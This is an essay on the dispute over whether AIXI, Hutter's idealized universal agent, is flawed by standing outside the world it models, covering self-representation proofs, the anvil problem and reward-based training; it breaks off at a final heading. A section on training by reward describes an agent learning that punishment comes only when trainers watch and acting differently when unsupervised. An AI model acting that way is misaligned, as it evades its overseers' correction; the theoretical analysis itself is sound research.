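# Is AIXI's separation of agent and world a fatal flaw? The dispute over Cartesian dualism in universal agent theory

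## AIXI and the assumption that the agent stands outside its world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory defines how an agent should act once it knows the probabilities of possible outcomes. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies those probabilities when the agent starts out knowing nothing. No computer can run AIXI. It is meant to define the best possible behaviour so that researchers can measure practical systems against it, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a "gold standard" for intelligent agents.

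Since 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe advanced AI, have disputed that standing. Their main objection is that AIXI sends actions to its world and receives percepts from it, but the computation that picks the actions is not part of that world. A real machine is a physical object that its surroundings can heat, damage or rebuild. How much this difference matters depends on the details of AIXI's definition.

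### Percepts, programs and the formula

In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns a percept, made up of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The reward can be zero in almost every cycle, as in a game of chess that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Each action and percept may depend on everything that has happened so far, which makes the setting far more general than the ones most learning algorithms are designed for.

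The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it needs a starting probability for each candidate. Solomonoff's proposal begins with a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feeds it fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The prior probability of a string of data is the sum of these chances over all programs whose output begins with that string. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Every hypothesis that fits the data stays in play, and the simple ones count for most. (The probabilities for the next symbol add up to slightly less than one, because some programs run on for ever without printing anything more. This shortfall, the semimeasure loss, becomes important in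 the argument over death.)

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out a theorem that justifies the prior. The theorem applies only when the data come from a computable probability distribution $\mu$. In that case, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff's predictions, summed over an infinite future, stay below a constant proportional to the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. Because this sum is finite, the errors must tend to zero.

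Solomonoff's predictor only watches. To get an agent, Hutter gave each program a second input. A program $q$ now reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and it must print the percept for one cycle before it reads the action for the next. Its weight is still $2^{-\ell(q)}$. In the words of Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the resulting sum generalizes Solomonoff's distribution "by including actions". AIXI then chooses its action in cycle $k$ by this rule:

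$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal computer, and $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ is its output when it runs program $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ in response to those actions. The percepts before cycle $k$ have already happened, so any program that would have printed something else is excluded. AIXI learns only through this exclusion. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. To its left, sums and maxima alternate, with one pair for each remaining cycle. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each $\max$ picks the best action for the situation reached by then. They follow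 the order of events, as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action that scores best, and the agent performs it. Environments that involve chance need no separate treatment because a mixture of deterministic programs already covers them.

### A small example

In one example, an agent has two buttons, left and right, perceives only rewards, and lives for five cycles. Only three programs are under consideration.

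| Program | Length | Share of weight | Behaviour | Total if the agent tries right first | Total if it always presses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 4/7 | Left pays 1, right pays 0 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 11 bits | 2/7 | Left pays 1, right pays 2 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 12 bits | 1/7 | Left pays 1 until the first press of right; from that press on, nothing pays | 0 | 5 |

Always pressing left gives a certain total reward of 5. Trying right first gives an expected total of (4·4 + 2·10 + 1·0)/7, or about 5.14, provided the agent then continues with whichever button looks better. Waiting one cycle before trying right lowers the expected total to 5. The agent therefore presses right at once, although right has the lower expected reward in that first cycle (4/7 against 1). With a lifetime of three cycles, trying right first gives an expected total of about 2.86 against a certain 3, so the agent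 stays with left. AIXI explores when the remaining lifetime is long enough to make up for the reward lost by exploring, and it has no separate incentive to explore.

If the agent presses right and gets a reward of 0, program B is ruled out because it predicted 2. A and C both predicted 0, so their weights stay in the ratio 4 to 1. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the general rule as the probability of the longer series of percepts, given the actions, divided by the probability of the shorter one. Here the probability of a 0 after right was 5/7, and the probability of a 0 and then a 1 after right and then left was 4/7. Dividing the second by the first gives a probability of 4/5 that pressing left will bring a reward of 1, so the agent presses left. If C is the true program, the agent gets no reward for the rest of its life.

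As that last case shows, AIXI is optimal only on average and can do badly in a particular environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include Hutter, states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights.

### Why nobody can run AIXI, and what AIXItl is

The real formula sums over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. One can still approximate the sum by running all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever it prints the required percepts. The total only rises and converges to the right value, but one can never tell how much is still to come. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call a function with this property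 lower semicomputable, meaning that a computable procedure yields estimates of it that never fall and that converge to it.

AIXI's hypotheses have this property, but its choices do not, because AIXI must compare expected rewards built from such sums, and an estimate that is still rising may change which action comes out ahead. An algorithm can output successive guesses at AIXI's action and eventually settle on a nearly optimal one, but no one can know that it has settled. Choosing the exact optimum may be even harder. Either way, as Wyeth and Hutter note, AIXI is less computable than the environments it considers, so the process that produces its actions lies outside its own hypothesis class.

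Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle, where $l$ limits a program's length and $t$ its computing time per cycle. AIXItl searches among policies, which are programs that choose actions, and each must also output an estimate of its future reward. Because a program could win by overstating its estimate, the algorithm first goes through all possible proofs up to a set length and keeps only programs of at most $l$ bits that provably never overstate their expected reward under the universal prior. In every cycle it runs each remaining program for at most $t$ steps, counts the estimate as zero if the program has not produced an output, and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl is at least as good, as measured by provably valid estimates, as any program within both limits that has a short enough proof.

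AIXItl takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle, which for $l = 1000$ is more than $10^{300}$ times $t$. Its code is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits. Unless the limits are small, then, its running time, not its length, keeps AIXItl out of the set of programs it examines.

### Where the formula separates agent from world

In the expression $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$, the actions are an input to the hypothesis $q$. No program in AIXI's class outputs actions, so each predicts what the agent would perceive if it took given actions, but not which actions it will take. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the 2025 paper, describes this in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) as Solomonoff induction on the percepts alone, with the actions as an extra input, and says that MIRI's researchers object to this step more loudly than to any other.

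The maxima over $a_{k+1}$ to $a_m$ contain a second assumption, that the agent will choose the best available action at every later step. In the example, the 10 in the row for program B includes four future presses of the right button, and the calculation does not allow for the possibility that a jammed circuit will press left instead. As Wyeth says, AIXI plans its decisions and does not predict them. Environments in AIXI's class can make a button do nothing or swap the effects of two buttons, because these are facts about which percepts follow which inputs, but they cannot alter the rule by which AIXI decides.

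Hutter's 2003 paper also describes agent and environment as two machines joined by two shared tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, and the agent's memory and reasoning are on its private tape. Hutter calls AIXI an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, by which he means that it is connected to one. The critics use the same word to mean that the environment computes the agent and can change it.

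Both camps explain the separation with a person playing a video game. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), written for MIRI, introduced a player called Alexei, and the fuller *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents him alongside AIXI's formula. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and is unsure only which one he is playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it. The second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her choice of action is itself a fact about it. Wyeth and Hutter also use the comparison and call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, so the two camps agree on what the formula assumes.

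"Cartesian" alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. In this debate the word has a narrower meaning, which is that the agent's computation lies on one side of a boundary, its hypotheses describe only the other side, and nothing but actions and percepts crosses. This meaning doesn't involve consciousness. Rob Bensinger, who wrote the most detailed version of MIRI's criticism, says in a note to *The Problem with AIXI* that he finds the analogy useful even though Solomonoff's framework contains nothing like human consciousness. Hutter leaves the question of AIXI's consciousness to philosophers. AIXI can be Cartesian in this sense and still perceive its own body. If a robot running AIXI points its camera at its own arm, the arm appears among its percepts like any other object, and AIXI can learn how it moves.

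### The two sides and the three claims

Hutter is on one side of the dispute, along with the researchers who developed universal artificial intelligence with him, including Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau, Peter Sunehag and, more recently, Wyeth. They had considered the problems of having a body before critics raised them. The 2003 paper warned that a robot that starts with no knowledge may drain its battery before it learns to recharge it. The 2012 overview asked whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm, and left the question open.

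On the other side are Bensinger, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all at MIRI. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued that AIXI is the wrong ideal to build towards. The main exchange between the two sides took place on the web forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, March 2014) presents the argument as a dialogue. According to a shorter version, the character "Rob" speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, while "Xia" is an invented defender of AIXI who need not share Hutter's views. Three AIXI specialists commented on a draft of this post and on the previous post, which was already public, and Bensinger published their comments anonymously. One found the dialogue far more thoughtful than the usual criticism of AIXI, but thought it needed tidying. In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares (2014) added his own case against a physical AIXItl. From 2018, MIRI's researchers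 pursued the objection as part of a broader topic, embedded agency.

The critics' case contains three claims, which often travel together.

The representation claim is that AIXI cannot represent itself, meaning that no hypothesis in its class describes a world in which some part computes AIXI's actions. Because the class is a precisely defined set of programs, the claim can be proved or disproved mathematically.

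The behaviour claim is that a physical machine built on AIXI's pattern would therefore act badly, by destroying itself out of curiosity, misjudging damage to its hardware, or passing up chances to improve itself. This follows from the representation claim only with a further premise about how much an agent must know of its own workings to behave sensibly. Program C in the example describes an action that ruins everything after it, and an agent can weigh that danger without any notion of a self. Even an agent with a perfect model of its own circuits could still step off a cliff if it knew nothing about cliffs.

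The foundation claim is that no extension of the theory can repair the fault, so a sound theory of intelligence must start somewhere else. Bensinger writes in his full text that Solomonoff induction "doesn't appear to be" a viable conceptual foundation for artificial intelligence, while the shorter version says it "isn't". Both versions give the Cartesian boundary as the reason, not uncomputability. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, because it covers theories that nobody had yet written down and because people can disagree about when a repaired AIXI stops being AIXI. Soares, for instance, considered connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code, but objected that the result would no longer be AIXItl.

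Some of AIXI's leading defenders now accept the first claim but reject the third. Genewein and colleagues list as one of the theory's shortcomings that AIXI lies outside its own class of environments and so cannot consider itself embedded in one. They then cite an extension of the theory that they say has addressed the problem.

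## Whether AIXI can represent itself

The representation claim follows because AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments and is not itself lower semicomputable, so no environment it considers can contain it. The first premise is part of AIXI's definition, and Hutter himself helped prove the second. The two sides disagree about how much the conclusion matters, since an agent may know much about itself without having a complete working copy of itself among its hypotheses.

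### Why AIXI is missing from its own class

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved by contradiction that no program computes AIXI's policy, whichever universal computer defines the prior. If some program did output AIXI's next action for every possible history, one could build an adversarial environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. This environment would be computable, so AIXI's class of environments would include it with positive weight.

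AIXI follows its own policy, so it receives only zero rewards and eventually expects less than a millionth of the maximum reward from continuing. The adversarial environment has predicted every percept correctly, so it still has at least its original weight of a millionth. If that environment is the true one, a single departure from the policy earns the maximum reward from then on, so departing is worth at least a millionth of the maximum. AIXI takes whichever action is worth more, so it must depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

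Even a lower semicomputable environment cannot have percepts that display AIXI's choice after every history. Such an environment would supply a test that eventually confirms the right action when someone proposes it. With a finite list of actions, one could test them all in parallel and wait for the confirmation. This would compute AIXI's action, which is incomputable.

Leike and Hutter also measured how far outside the class AIXI lies, using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are beyond what an ordinary computer can solve. A quantity is limit computable if a program can output guesses that converge to it, even if the guesses rise and fall along the way. Anything higher in the hierarchy needs an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can, such as whether a given program ever stops.

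| Quantity | Place on the scale |
|---|---|
| An environment in AIXI's class | Lower semicomputable |
| Solomonoff's probability for a whole sequence | Lower semicomputable |
| Solomonoff's probability for the next symbol, given the past | Limit computable, but not lower semicomputable |
| A nearly best action, with a finite lifetime | Limit computable |
| The best action, with a finite lifetime | At most one level above limit computable |
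| The best action, with an endless lifetime and later rewards counting for less (original definition) | At most two levels above limit computable, and for some universal computers certainly above it |

Choosing an exactly optimal action ranks higher than choosing a nearly optimal one because actions can tie. If two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates of their values keep getting closer, and no finite amount of computation can distinguish a tie from a very small difference.

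Leike and Hutter point out a loophole in the proof. For one fixed lifetime there are only finitely many different policies, and a finite table can list the best action for every history. A program containing that table computes AIXI's policy for that lifetime, although no general method finds the right table for every lifetime. Strictly speaking, then, the representation claim is false for an AIXI with a single fixed lifetime, so Leike and Hutter treat finite-lifetime AIXI as a procedure that accepts any lifetime as an input. The exception has little practical value. With one-bit percepts and a lifetime of a hundred cycles, the table has about $10^{30}$ entries. Unless a far shorter program computes the same policy, a hypothesis that contains this policy starts with almost no weight.

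In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob makes a parallel argument about AIXItl, which he calls "computable but big". AIXItl runs for far longer in each cycle than it allows any program it examines, so no such program can repeat its calculation step by step. This is weaker than the proof about AIXI, because a faster program might arrive at the same actions through a different calculation. In any single cycle, one of the examined programs does produce the same action, because AIXItl performs whatever action its highest-scoring program outputs.

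### When the gap affects what AIXI can learn

AIXI's learning guarantees require the true environment, but not the agent, to be in the class. If a robot ran AIXI on an impossibly powerful chip, everything in its world except the chip could still follow computable rules, given the chip's commands as inputs. The class would then contain the true environment even though it doesn't contain AIXI. Leike and Hutter call the assumption that the true environment is in the class "rather weak", because the class is so large.

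Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, accept this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) for a single agent that interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts. They object when the environment contains a second AIXI. If the first agent observes the second's actions, those actions are part of its percepts, and no lower semicomputable rule generates those percepts exactly. The true environment is then outside the class, so theorems that assume it is inside no longer apply.

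The grain of truth condition fails here. It requires an agent's hypothesis class to include the process that generates its history, which is hard to satisfy when that process includes other agents of the same kind. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only opponents who cooperate until some set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of such opponents is another strategy of the same form, so two players who reason this way each have the other in their class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy outside the class. Leike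 and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. They also built a much larger class that avoids the problem, using reflective oracles.

The gap also matters if an agent tries to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove any useful guarantee about the action sequence in that case, so they analysed the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

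### How much of itself AIXI can model

A hypothesis can describe AIXI's machine without reproducing all of its calculations. This is the first reply given by Xia, who defends AIXI in *The Problem with AIXI*. She proposes fitting AIXItl with a scanner that sweeps over its transistors and sends it a 0 or a 1 for the state of each. Together with a camera, the scanner would let AIXItl learn how its circuits are built and how their states correlate with what it sees and does. In a comment on the post, Wyeth says Hutter holds a similar view, that an agent which watches itself act will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. Xia's scanner is meant to let the agent observe that part as well.

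Rob answers that even perfect data about the transistors would not change one of AIXI's assumptions. Because of the maxima in its formula, AIXI would still predict that its future actions will result from correct updating on its present memories. This describes the formula accurately, but it is an objection to how AIXI plans. In making it, Rob concedes that AIXI's hypotheses can contain detailed models of AIXI's hardware.

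Xia also says that small minds can think about large things. Mathematicians prove theorems about uncomputable objects, and a brain can think about a galaxy. Leike and Hutter's paper is a finite text that makes true statements about AIXI. But a hypothesis in AIXI's class must assign probabilities to percepts, and a general theorem about AIXI rarely determines what a particular AIXI will do next. A program could still use such theorems to rule out some of AIXI's behaviour and treat the rest as chance, since the class includes environments that involve chance. Such a program would partially model AIXI, predicting some choices correctly and assigning probabilities to others.

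The first of the three specialists whose comments Bensinger published accepted that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but said that the same seems true of humans and perhaps of every agent. The specialist had no formal version of this claim, and admitted so, but thought that the useful kind of understanding is knowing how observations and rewards depend on earlier observations and actions, and that AIXI has this kind.

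This is hard to dispute as a description of people, since nobody knows the state of every neuron in their own head, yet people mostly avoid destroying themselves. But it needs qualifying as a general law. Leike and colleagues use the standard result that a program can have access to its own complete source code. A program cannot, however, correctly predict its own output if it then uses the prediction to output something else. Their larger hypothesis class also shows that an idealized agent can be among its own hypotheses. So AIXI's particular gap comes from how Hutter defined its hypothesis class, and other definitions can close it.

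### The better reasoner that is already inside

Xia's most ambitious reply is that AIXI already has access to any improved reasoner the critics might design. Such a "naturalized" reasoner would presumably be a computer program, and AIXI's hypothesis class contains every program that predicts percepts, so it includes the reasoner's predictions. If they are better than the others, AIXI will come to rely on them. A commenter called Cyan made the same point on the post, saying that the idea Bensinger thought was missing from AIXI's hypotheses was there "by definition".

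A property called dominance gives this argument its mathematical support. Let $\xi$ be AIXI's weighted mixture of all its hypotheses, and let $\nu$ be any one of them, with starting weight $w_\nu$. Then, for every sequence of actions $a$ and percepts $e$,

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t)\;\ge\; w_\nu\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t).$$

Each side of the inequality contains the probability of the percepts given the actions. The inequality holds because $\nu$'s contribution is one of the terms summed in $\xi$. A reasoner that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, so over an entire lifetime it can never predict better than AIXI by more than 1,000 bits of accumulated evidence. As *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) puts it, no hypothesis in the class is "more than boundedly better supported" than the predictor. Dominance makes no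 assumption about where the percepts come from, so it still holds when there is a second AIXI. The first AIXI may never learn the exact truth about the second, but it will predict the second almost as well as the best model in its class does.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob answers that AIXI promotes programs for their past success in predicting percepts. Suppose one program reasons like a scientist who knows that the machine is a physical object. Other, simpler programs will agree with it about everything that has happened so far and then make absurd predictions about the first serious change to the machine. AIXI can't tell them apart from its experience before that change. Rob says that containing a good reasoner isn't enough, because a system that ran all programs and never updated their weights would contain one too.

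A simple calculation supports him on this point. Suppose the robot opens its own casing for the first time, and AIXI gave a probability of 1/128 to what happens, while the better reasoner gave it a probability close to 1. AIXI has used seven of the 1,000 bits of error that the bound allows. The bound still holds comfortably, but it offers little protection against mistakes that, like this one, may leave the agent beyond repair.

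AIXI's choices also affect which programs it can test. Meulemans and colleagues describe a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a very high weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain policy brings zero reward forever. If that policy earns a tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it and never learns that the hypothesis is false. A better program in AIXI's hypothesis class would predict this correctly, but AIXI would never collect the evidence that could raise that program's weight. This is a general problem with learning from one's own choices, and an agent that could represent itself perfectly might have it too.

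### "This part of the world is me"

In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger replied to Cyan that AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical one. A physical hypothesis describes what the world contains, and an indexical hypothesis describes where in that world the thinker is. Someone with perfect plans of two identical rooms may still not know which one she is in. Bensinger agreed that AIXI's hypothesis class includes simulated scientists who regard themselves as physical objects, but said it lacks any representation of AIXI as "me", the agent doing the hypothesizing.

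His concession about physical hypotheses was, if anything, too generous, since the class excludes a physically possible world in which a second AIXI acts in plain view. His point about indexical hypotheses is also too broad. A program that simulates a building with two robots has to print the images from one robot's camera and send AIXI's actions to one robot's motors. It thereby implies which eyes and hands are AIXI's, and AIXI can test both. If the program prints images from the wrong robot, the next percept rules it out. These programs don't normally specify where AIXI's choices are made, because they receive the choices as input. The critics propose bridge hypotheses, which would let an agent revise the link it assumes between its experiences and physical states in the world.

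AIXI might still find its own computer by observation. A commenter called dankane imagined AIXI discovering a large machine whose outputs always match its own actions, and concluding that those outputs are what affect the world. Bensinger thought the scenario reasonable, but he expected AIXI to regard the machine as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and to experiment on it more freely than one would on oneself. Dankane replied that if AIXI expects its actions to lose all effect once the machine breaks, it has enough reason to be careful with it.

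Another commenter, V_V, offered a counterexample to the claim that AIXI's hypotheses cannot locate the chooser in the world. It is a hypothesis in which AIXI's next action takes effect as usual, but the program then ignores everything AIXI sends, and a subroutine called AGENT, which is part of the simulated world, chooses the actions instead. If the next action drops an anvil on AGENT, later rewards will be lower, and AIXI can take that into account. AIXI's hypothesis class contains such programs because a program need not use its inputs. AGENT can only be a computable approximation of AIXI, and V_V was not sure that this was a severe problem.

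The example shows that AIXI can consider something very close to "that machine will be making my decisions". It is less clear whether AIXI would give the idea much weight. A program of this kind has to specify AGENT, while an ordinary program receives AIXI's actions as input. It also has to specify when the handover happens, and picking out a typical cycle around the millionth takes about 20 bits unless some simple event marks it. As long as the hardware works and AGENT chooses as AIXI would, both programs predict the same percepts, so the ordinary one keeps its greater weight. A program in which the handover has already happened has no influence on AIXI's decisions, because every action has the same value in it. V_V also raised the problem of weights, and asked how AIXI would learn to favour such programs in a world where some mistakes are permanent. V_V suggested that humans seem to manage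 it with inborn expectations and teaching, and that something similar might work for AIXI.

### Two identical machines

Suppose two identical machines run AIXI in the same room, and an anvil crushes one while the other watches. Rob says in the dialogue that two such machines could never fully understand each other. Leike and Hutter's proof supports this, at least for exact models. Rob also says that neither machine could draw direct inferences from the other's computations to its own. Whether that is true depends on what the surviving machine is trying to infer.

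A commenter called matheist, discussing AIXItl, gave the two machines cameras, mirrors and a cable through which each could read the other's observations and rewards. After years of this, matheist suggested, the shortest program that explains all the data might treat both machines the same way. When the anvil destroys one machine, the cable starts delivering garbage to the other. That program then predicts that an anvil would turn the survivor's own percepts into garbage as well. Another commenter objected that the survivor's own stream of percepts has not ended, and that the twin's destruction is just another observation in it. That is true, but a rule learned from one machine can still apply to another.

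The survivor's conclusion depends on the length of the competing programs. A program that makes an exception for the survivor fits the data equally well, since no anvil has ever hit the survivor. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, the shared rule is favoured by about a million to one. If the exception somehow makes the program 20 bits shorter, the odds are reversed, and watching more twins die would not change them, because both programs predict those deaths equally well. Cyan's intuition was that exceptions cost bits, because such a program has to single out one piece of the universe as special. A commenter called itaibn0 answered that every program AIXI takes seriously already singles out that piece, since AIXI's percepts come from there and its actions go there. Cyan thought that this was a different and harmless kind of special treatment, which AIXI could learn about like any other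 fact. (Bensinger's separate argument that predicting an end to experience costs extra bits doesn't apply directly here, because the shared rule predicts garbage and not an end.)

If the shared rule wins, the survivor can infer that an anvil would ruin its camera and disable its arm. It cannot infer that it would stop choosing, because the formula still selects the best action for every remaining cycle. Under the shared rule, actions after the damage no longer move anything, so they all have the same value. If the garbage also brings less reward than the survivor now expects, the survivor has a reason to avoid anvils.

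## Whether AIXI can learn that it can die

*Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the argument, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and its computable variant would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity. He argued that neither can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation. Bensinger added a narrower argument about prediction. AIXI's experience consists entirely of percepts followed by more percepts. When a physical AIXI predicts what would happen if it dropped an anvil on its own hardware, it compares the percepts that might come next and, according to Bensinger, never gives serious weight to the possibility that none will.

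In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia asks what AIXI would expect instead, and Rob says that this depends on its past. An AIXI that has spent its life in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing it. If dirt has often blurred its camera, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. If it has studied its own hardware, it might expect to fly, because its body would no longer weigh it down.

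But an agent that doesn't foresee its death still needs a reason to drop the anvil. As in the earlier example with two buttons, AIXI tries something unknown only when the reward it expects makes up for the risk. If it expected less reward after dropping the anvil, for whatever reason, it would not drop it. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore requires AIXI to give too much weight to programs in which smashing the hardware brings reward, and too little to programs in which doing so is disastrous.

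### Whether an ending costs extra bits

Rob's argument about those weights starts with a program that has predicted every percept so far and halts when the anvil lands. Deleting the halting instruction gives a shorter program that fits the same data and keeps running. AIXI has never observed a halt, so no evidence favours the longer program. If the instruction and the condition that triggers it take ten bits, the shorter program has about a thousand times the weight, and it keeps this advantage until the anvil lands. Rob says the same of a program that prints some null percept for ever.

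Rob compares AIXI to a person whose toaster has burned and cut them all morning, in one implausible way after another. He asks what probability this person should give to the universe ceasing to exist the next time they try to make toast. A Solomonoff inductor would view its own death in roughly this way, he says.

Xia replies that one of an inductor's best guesses for continuing the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 is 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, so an inductor can predict endless zeros if the trend leads there. Rob answers that when AIXI reaches a cliff, its history will be very different from this steady decline. It will rise and fall irregularly, and every run of zeros and every punishment in it will have ended.

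The commenter itaibn0 described a case in which the history does show a trend. A single AIXI runs on eight machines in different places, and the machines share all their data. When someone destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. After losing five machines, it has good grounds to predict the effect of losing the other three. Another commenter, lmm, doubted that AIXI could get from blank images to the conclusion that its goals would suffer. But AIXI predicts rewards as well as images, so if each loss lowers its reward, it can learn this like any other regularity. itaibn0 replied that if the losses didn't lower its reward, even a naturalized reasoner would have no reason to protect the machines.

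Cyan thought Rob was comparing the wrong programs. A program that predicts camera images by simulating a physical world already implies what an anvil does to a camera and the circuits behind it, so it needs no extra instruction to make the images end. As with the two identical machines, Cyan expected the program that exempts AIXI's own hardware from physics to need the extra bits. Most other programs that make unphysical predictions would fail early, while AIXI was still learning how the world works.

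What such a program outputs after the anvil falls depends on how it turns its simulated world into percepts. Suppose it simulates a room and prints the signal on one particular wire. Once the anvil has crushed the wire, the program might wait forever for the next signal, print a zero for "no signal", or print whatever voltage appears where the wire used to be. These three rules may differ in length by only a few bits, and nothing AIXI observes before the anvil falls helps it choose between them. But under all three, AIXI's later actions no longer move anything. A program in which clear images kept arriving and the motors kept responding would need a good deal of extra code. Rob's argument is therefore weak against programs that simulate the hardware, though it is strong against programs that only continue a pattern in the data. Neither Rob nor Cyan calculated any program lengths.

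### Training by reward, and other patches

Xia would rather leave AIXI's hypotheses alone and change its behaviour through reward. She takes up Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and press a button to reward it for doing the right thing. This person would lower the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, so AIXI would need no idea of death to stay away from anvils. Xia adds that Solomonoff inductors are very good at generalizing. After encountering eight deadly things that hurt more the closer it came, AIXI would predict that a ninth would do the same.

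Rob objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If a danger is so exotic that the trainers would overlook it, AIXI can correctly predict that they won't press the button. AIXI might also notice that a hand moves towards the button before every punishment, and suspect that cliff edges are harmless when nobody is watching. If it tested this by walking along an edge unsupervised, it would receive no punishment. Training is even harder for some jobs, such as rescuing mountain climbers, because trainers cannot simply punish a robot for going near cliffs if it has to work there.

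The size of the punishment is also hard to set. If AIXI suspects that a large reward lies at the foot of the cliff, a small punishment won't stop it from jumping. Rob estimates that the expected punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect in its lifetime, but avoiding a punishment that large might take priority over everything else AIXI does. An infinite punishment would be worse, because any program that predicted an infinite loss could then control AIXI's decisions, however improbable the program was.

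Unsupervised cliffs are the most serious of these difficulties. Any agent that cares only about a reward button will learn when its trainers are away, but one that expected the fall to end its rewards would still keep back from the edge. (Wyeth later redefined what AIXI does after someone has tampered with its actions, so that careful tampering could teach it more.)

Xia also points out that AIXI ignores all rewards after the last cycle of its lifetime, which she considers equivalent to being dead. Rob replies that the programmers fix this cycle in advance, and an accident can happen sooner. She suggests deleting every program in which good rewards continue after signs that AIXI is about to die, but somebody would have to list every sequence of camera pixels that might come before its death. She also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses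 its body. Rob thinks this false belief would distort AIXI's other predictions, unless AIXI worked out that people had merely kept it in an unpleasant chamber for a while.

Xia's most precise proposal gives the programs a third symbol, 2, which stands for death. As Rob says, the label alone would achieve nothing, because AIXI would still predict more 0s and 1s after a 2. So Xia also deletes every program that prints anything other than 2 after a 2. At that point, she says, one might as well allow programs that halt. Rob doesn't object to this definition, but returns to his argument about program length, that an AIXI that has only seen 0s and 1s will never strongly expect a 2.

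### Programs that fall silent

Rob and Xia both assume that someone would have to add endings to AIXI's hypotheses. Years later, Wyeth corrected this in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*. Standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs print some percepts and then loop forever without printing another, which has the same effect as halting. Nobody could remove all these programs, because no algorithm can decide in general which programs will stop printing.

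The semimeasure loss measures how much weight such programs have. Suppose that, of the total weight of all programs that fit AIXI's history, 80% belongs to programs that will answer its next action with a reward of 1, 10% to programs that will answer with a reward of 0, and 10% to programs that will never print anything again. AIXI then gives probability 0.8 to the reward of 1 and 0.1 to the reward of 0. These add up to 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the loss. In general, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, the loss is

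$$L_\xi(h,a) \;=\; 1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a),$$

where the sum runs over every percept $e$ that could come next.

Bensinger told Cyan that even a halting program doesn't describe a world without AIXI, and is closer to a prediction that everything, including AIXI, ends. Cyan answered that a sequence predictor's hypotheses are models of whole universes, although it predicts only its own input. Wyeth's silent programs support Cyan, because a program can simulate a world in which an anvil destroys AIXI's machine, and then keep simulating that world without ever printing another percept.

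### What an ending is worth to AIXI

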